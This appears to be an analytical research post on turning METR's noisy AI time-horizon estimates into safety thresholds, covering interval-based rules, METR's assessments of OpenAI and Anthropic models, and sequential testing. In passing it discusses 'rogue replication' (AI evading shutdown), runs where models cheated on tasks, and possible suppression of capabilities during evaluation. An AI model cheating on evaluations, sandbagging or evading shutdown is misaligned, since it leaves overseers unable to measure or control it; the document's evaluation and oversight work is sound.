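METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The three rules give these answers:

| Threshold | Point estimate | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | crossed | crossed | crossed |
| 8 hours | crossed | not crossed | crossed |
| 40 hours | not crossed | not crossed | crossed |
| 80 hours | not crossed | not crossed | not crossed |

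The rules give the same answer only for thresholds below 5.3 hours or above 66 hours. These two limits differ by a factor of 12.5, or 3.6 doublings, which is 13 to 16 months of progress at doubling times of 3.6 to 4.3 months.

A rough probability is more useful here than a yes or no. If the uncertainty in ln h follows a bell curve whose lower and upper halves have different widths, dividing the distance from the estimate to each end of the interval by 1.96 gives a standard deviation of 0.42 below the estimate and 0.87 above it. Eight hours is 0.97 standard deviations below the estimate, so the chance that the horizon exceeds eight hours is roughly 80%. Forty hours is 1.4 standard deviations above it, so the chance of exceeding 40 hours is roughly 10%. The developer should trigger an 8-hour threshold unless a false alarm is at least four times as bad as a missed crossing, and a 40-hour threshold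 only if a missed crossing is at least nine times as bad as a false alarm.

This calculation treats the spread of the bootstrap results as a probability, but that spread leaves out errors in the curve and the human times. Those errors matter a lot for the eight-hour threshold. Using a slope shared by all models gives an estimate of 8 hours 20 minutes and lowers the chance of exceeding eight hours to a little over 50%. Using only the private tasks gives an estimate of about 7 hours and a chance of a little under 50%. The result for 40 hours is less sensitive because none of these changes raises the estimate.

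OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raises the same problem on the newer suite, where Faisal reports a horizon of about a working week, right at a 40-hour threshold. Without an interval, nobody can apply either limit rule, and the point estimate is no better than chance for deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold.

### How METR used horizons to rule out danger

METR's assessments of OpenAI's models in 2025 are the clearest case of a time horizon informing a safety decision. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the GPT-5 evaluation as a step forward because it covered the risk from near-future models as well as from GPT-5 itself. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to lead to AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise causes a rapid intelligence explosion.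 It reached the same conclusion about "rogue replication", meaning AI that can acquire and keep the resources to run independently of people and evade shutdown.

"Incremental" meant an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, which lengthened the time horizon by a factor of about 1.5 according to METR's estimates. METR later called this definition circular because it assumed a limit on what the assessment was supposed to predict. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR instead asked what models OpenAI might have within six months.

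The new model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then projected forward:

1. It used the hierarchical bootstrap to draw many plausible pairs of a current horizon and a growth rate for OpenAI's models.
2. It extended each pair into the future, starting the clock 60 days early in case OpenAI had similarly capable models in internal use before the release.
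3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons.

The result for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. Growth alone, at one doubling every four months over roughly seven months, would bring 2 hours 42 minutes to about nine hours, and uncertainty accounts for the rest. METR then rounded up generously to an upper bound of 20 hours because other ways of extrapolating gave different answers. It judged that a model with a 20-hour horizon would still not pose either danger.

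This is an upper-limit rule with a large margin, since 20 hours is almost three doublings above the measured horizon. But METR gave no figure for the horizon at which it would start to worry. It used expert judgement to link 20 hours to "low risk", supported by arguments about work outside the suite. For instance, METR reasoned that a tenfold speed-up needs nearly full automation of engineering, because reviewing and correcting an AI's code probably takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it. It also cited its own trial from early 2025, in which experienced developers gained little or nothing from AI tools even on short tasks, although models' horizons were already about an hour. In METR's January note, Thomas Kwa wrote that a proper conversion would require knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking and coding by hand when they work with an AI on tasks of a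 given length.

METR also tested whether its own choices could be hiding a dangerous model:

| Treatment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 2 h 42 min |
| Leaving out 7 faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Counting cheating runs as passes | about 3 h 50 min |
| Both changes | about 5 h 15 min (2 h to 17.4 h) |

Even the upper bound of the most generous interval was below 20 hours. METR also gave the model two software projects that it estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and graded the results by hand. The model and an earlier version of it failed all five attempts at each project.

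Part of the case depended on information from OpenAI. The company assured METR that it had not suppressed the model's abilities, knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements. OpenAI also gave METR confidential information relevant to the 20-hour bound. In its safety document for the model, OpenAI concluded that the model "does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement". OpenAI applies additional safeguards to models at the High level.

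A model from another developer soon exceeded the 13-hour worst-case projection. In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, which it later corrected to 12, and in March an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least 16 hours". These results don't refute the projection, because it covered only OpenAI's models and METR had since changed its task suite. But they suggest that a bound meant to be aggressive was close to the ordinary pace of the leading developers. METR had warned that it couldn't rule out a break in the trend, and that it had only about eight months of experience with forward projections.

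### When the suite could no longer rule things out

The method needs a suite that can measure the upper bound, and by 2025 it was already doubtful that METR's suite could. METR constructed a hypothetical "composite" agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR noted that these figures were biased upwards, because choosing the best agent on each task favors the luckiest one. The suite could therefore measure GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but not a model that had actually reached the 20-hour bound.

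This problem appeared in the published estimates a month later. Claude Opus 4.5's upper limit on TH1.0 was 20 hours 25 minutes, so a rule that flags any model whose upper limit exceeds 20 hours would have flagged it. In January, the same model's upper limit on TH1.1 was about 12 hours, so the rule would no longer have flagged it, although the model hadn't changed. After METR's March correction to its fitting code, Opus 4.6's upper limit was 66 hours.

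Passes can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but ruling that out takes failures on long tasks. TH1.1 has plenty of tasks that a strong model can pass but few that it reliably fails, so METR can say with some confidence that Opus 4.6's horizon is above five hours, but not with the same confidence that it is below 40 hours. A developer arguing that a model is low risk needs an upper bound, which becomes unreliable before the lower bound does as models approach the suite's ceiling.

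Anthropic's risk reports went through the same change. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence from Anthropic's own suites of AI research tasks, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to show much about risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field.

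That argument is reasonable, but it works only after release. METR's published horizon for Opus 4.6, with an upper limit of 66 hours, could not have supported the conclusion by itself.

In August, Anthropic said it still did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, but it was less confident of this than before because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to "saturate" (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research.

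### A threshold on the pace of research

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises Anthropic's updated threshold as two conditions, neither of which refers to task length. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speed-up must plausibly come from AI doing AI research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

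To judge how close Anthropic was to the threshold, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic gave it access to. The list includes metrics on the main stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model, but not time horizons.

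The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The three rules give different results here, as they do for Opus 4.6, because the estimate is slightly below 2, the lower limit is well below it and the upper limit is well above it. Under the same bell-curve approximation, the chance that the ratio exceeds 2 is about 40%.

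The estimate also depends on the choice of analysis, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternatives. It was 1.4 when METR included all developers' models. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone would also fit steady progress with one jump at Mythos. The speed-up becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included, and outsiders can't test those.

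Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, which bears on the threshold's second condition. Readers can't check most of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

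So an assessment with far more access than any time-horizon evaluation still produced an interval that extended on both sides of the threshold, and people interpreted the result differently. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had crossed it, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

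Cotra's argument also connects this threshold to the tenfold speed-up that METR had treated as a danger sign in 2025. Capabilities grow through both computing power and better algorithms. If AI doubles overall progress through algorithms alone, she reasons, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two inputs matter about equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Keeping up the faster pace takes even more labour as easy ideas run out, so she arrives at about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. If she is right, the company is already near a speed-up that METR had judged unlikely for models up to about May 2026, and no measured horizon marked that point in advance.

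### Writing a threshold that a noisy measurement can serve

A threshold defined only as "a time horizon above eight hours" is ambiguous. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours by METR's standard method, about 7 hours on the private tasks and about 70 minutes at an 80% success rate, so whether it has crossed the threshold depends on which figure the developer uses. A usable threshold specifies the task suite, the success rate, the statistic and the treatment of cheating. For example, a developer could turn on safeguards when the upper 95% limit of the 50% horizon on TH2, with cheating runs counted as failures, exceeds 40 hours.

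A threshold that names a suite becomes a problem when METR replaces that suite. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on TH1.1 than on TH1.0, so the same model could cross a threshold because the tasks changed. The evaluator would have to measure several models on both versions and adjust the threshold to match. A relative threshold, such as four times the horizon of a named older model on the same suite, would avoid some of this. The ratio would also be easier to measure precisely, because the two models' estimates share some of their error.

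Another remedy is to set the trigger several doublings below the dangerous level. A rough estimate of that margin starts with sampling error, which is one doubling for a model well inside the suite's range. ErnestScribbler estimated that a consistent error in the human times could add a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. If these errors are independent, they combine to about 1.6 doublings. Six months of growth before the next assessment adds 1.5 more. The total is about three doublings, close to METR's margin for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For a dangerous level of 40 hours, this puts the trigger at just under five hours, which Opus 4.5 reached in December 2025.

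The amount of warning that three doublings give depends on the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. A threshold set on the 80% horizon can easily fall in that range, since three doublings below two hours is 15 minutes. A model could go from 15 to 30 minutes with little real improvement, so the margin would be smaller than it looks.

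Sequential testing reduces the number of long tasks needed for a decision near the threshold. The evaluator gives the model one task at a time and stops as soon as the result is clear. Suppose the evaluator wants to tell a 20-hour horizon from an 80-hour one, using tasks from unrelated families that each take people 40 hours. With a slope of 0.87, a model with the 20-hour horizon passes 35% of the tasks and one with the 80-hour horizon passes 65%. Each pass multiplies the odds that the model has the longer horizon by 1.8, and each failure divides them by 1.8. Stopping once passes and failures differ by five gives the wrong answer less than 5% of the time.

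| Slope | Lead needed to stop | Average number of tasks | Tasks for a fixed-size test with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 5 | 16 | about 30 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 31 | about 60 |

A model whose horizon is exactly 40 hours would take longer to test, 25 tasks on average with a slope of 0.87, and the verdict would be random. No test can avoid that randomness, but a margin makes it less harmful.

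The calculation also shows why METR could add long tasks only around the threshold. An evaluator can decide whether a model passes half of 40-hour tasks without fitting a curve or having any results on ten-second tasks. Thirty such tasks with one timed human attempt each would cost about $60,000 in wages at METR's minimum rate. They would not settle whether a model had crossed a 200-hour threshold, and if a model passed nearly all of them, METR would again have only a lower bound on its time horizon. If experts have overestimated the tasks and they really take people 20 hours, the test is for a 20-hour threshold instead. Timed attempts on these tasks are therefore worth paying for, even if METR uses estimates elsewhere in the suite.

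Testing successive models also raises the chance of a false alarm, though this is a smaller problem. Under the point-estimate rule, a model at half the threshold has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. If a developer releases five such models and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 12%. If the models share errors, this chance is lower, but one faulty suite can produce several false alarms or missed crossings in a row.

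### Whether a noisy alarm is good enough

People who want to keep using time horizons in safety rules can reply that an early warning doesn't have to be precise. It only has to prompt an investigation while there is still time, and a false alarm then means a few weeks of extra testing. By the cost formula, an evaluator who thinks a missed crossing is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary investigation should act at a 5% chance. By that standard, Opus 4.6's roughly 10% chance of a horizon above 40 hours was reason enough to look more closely in March 2026. The same 10% would be a poor reason to halt a release, which is far more disruptive than further testing. A developer could therefore use the upper limit to trigger more tests and require stronger evidence before taking more disruptive measures.

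The reply is sound as long as the upper-limit rule doesn't trigger for every new leading model. On TH1.1, the upper limits were 66 hours for Opus 4.6, 55 for Mythos Preview and 40 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a rule with a 30-hour threshold would have triggered for all three. If the rule always triggers, the developer learns only that it has a leading model. The investigation that follows also has to use other evidence, because running the same suite again would give the same wide interval.

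The time an evaluation takes also affects where a threshold should be set. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation. OpenAI warned METR on 12 November 2025 that a bug might have affected the version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under test, and METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version of its report two days later. The investigation inside Anthropic took eleven weeks. METR's finding that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold was published on 5 November, almost four months later. Horizons double in about four months, so an early-warning threshold that takes this long to check should be at least one doubling lower than one a developer can check in a week.
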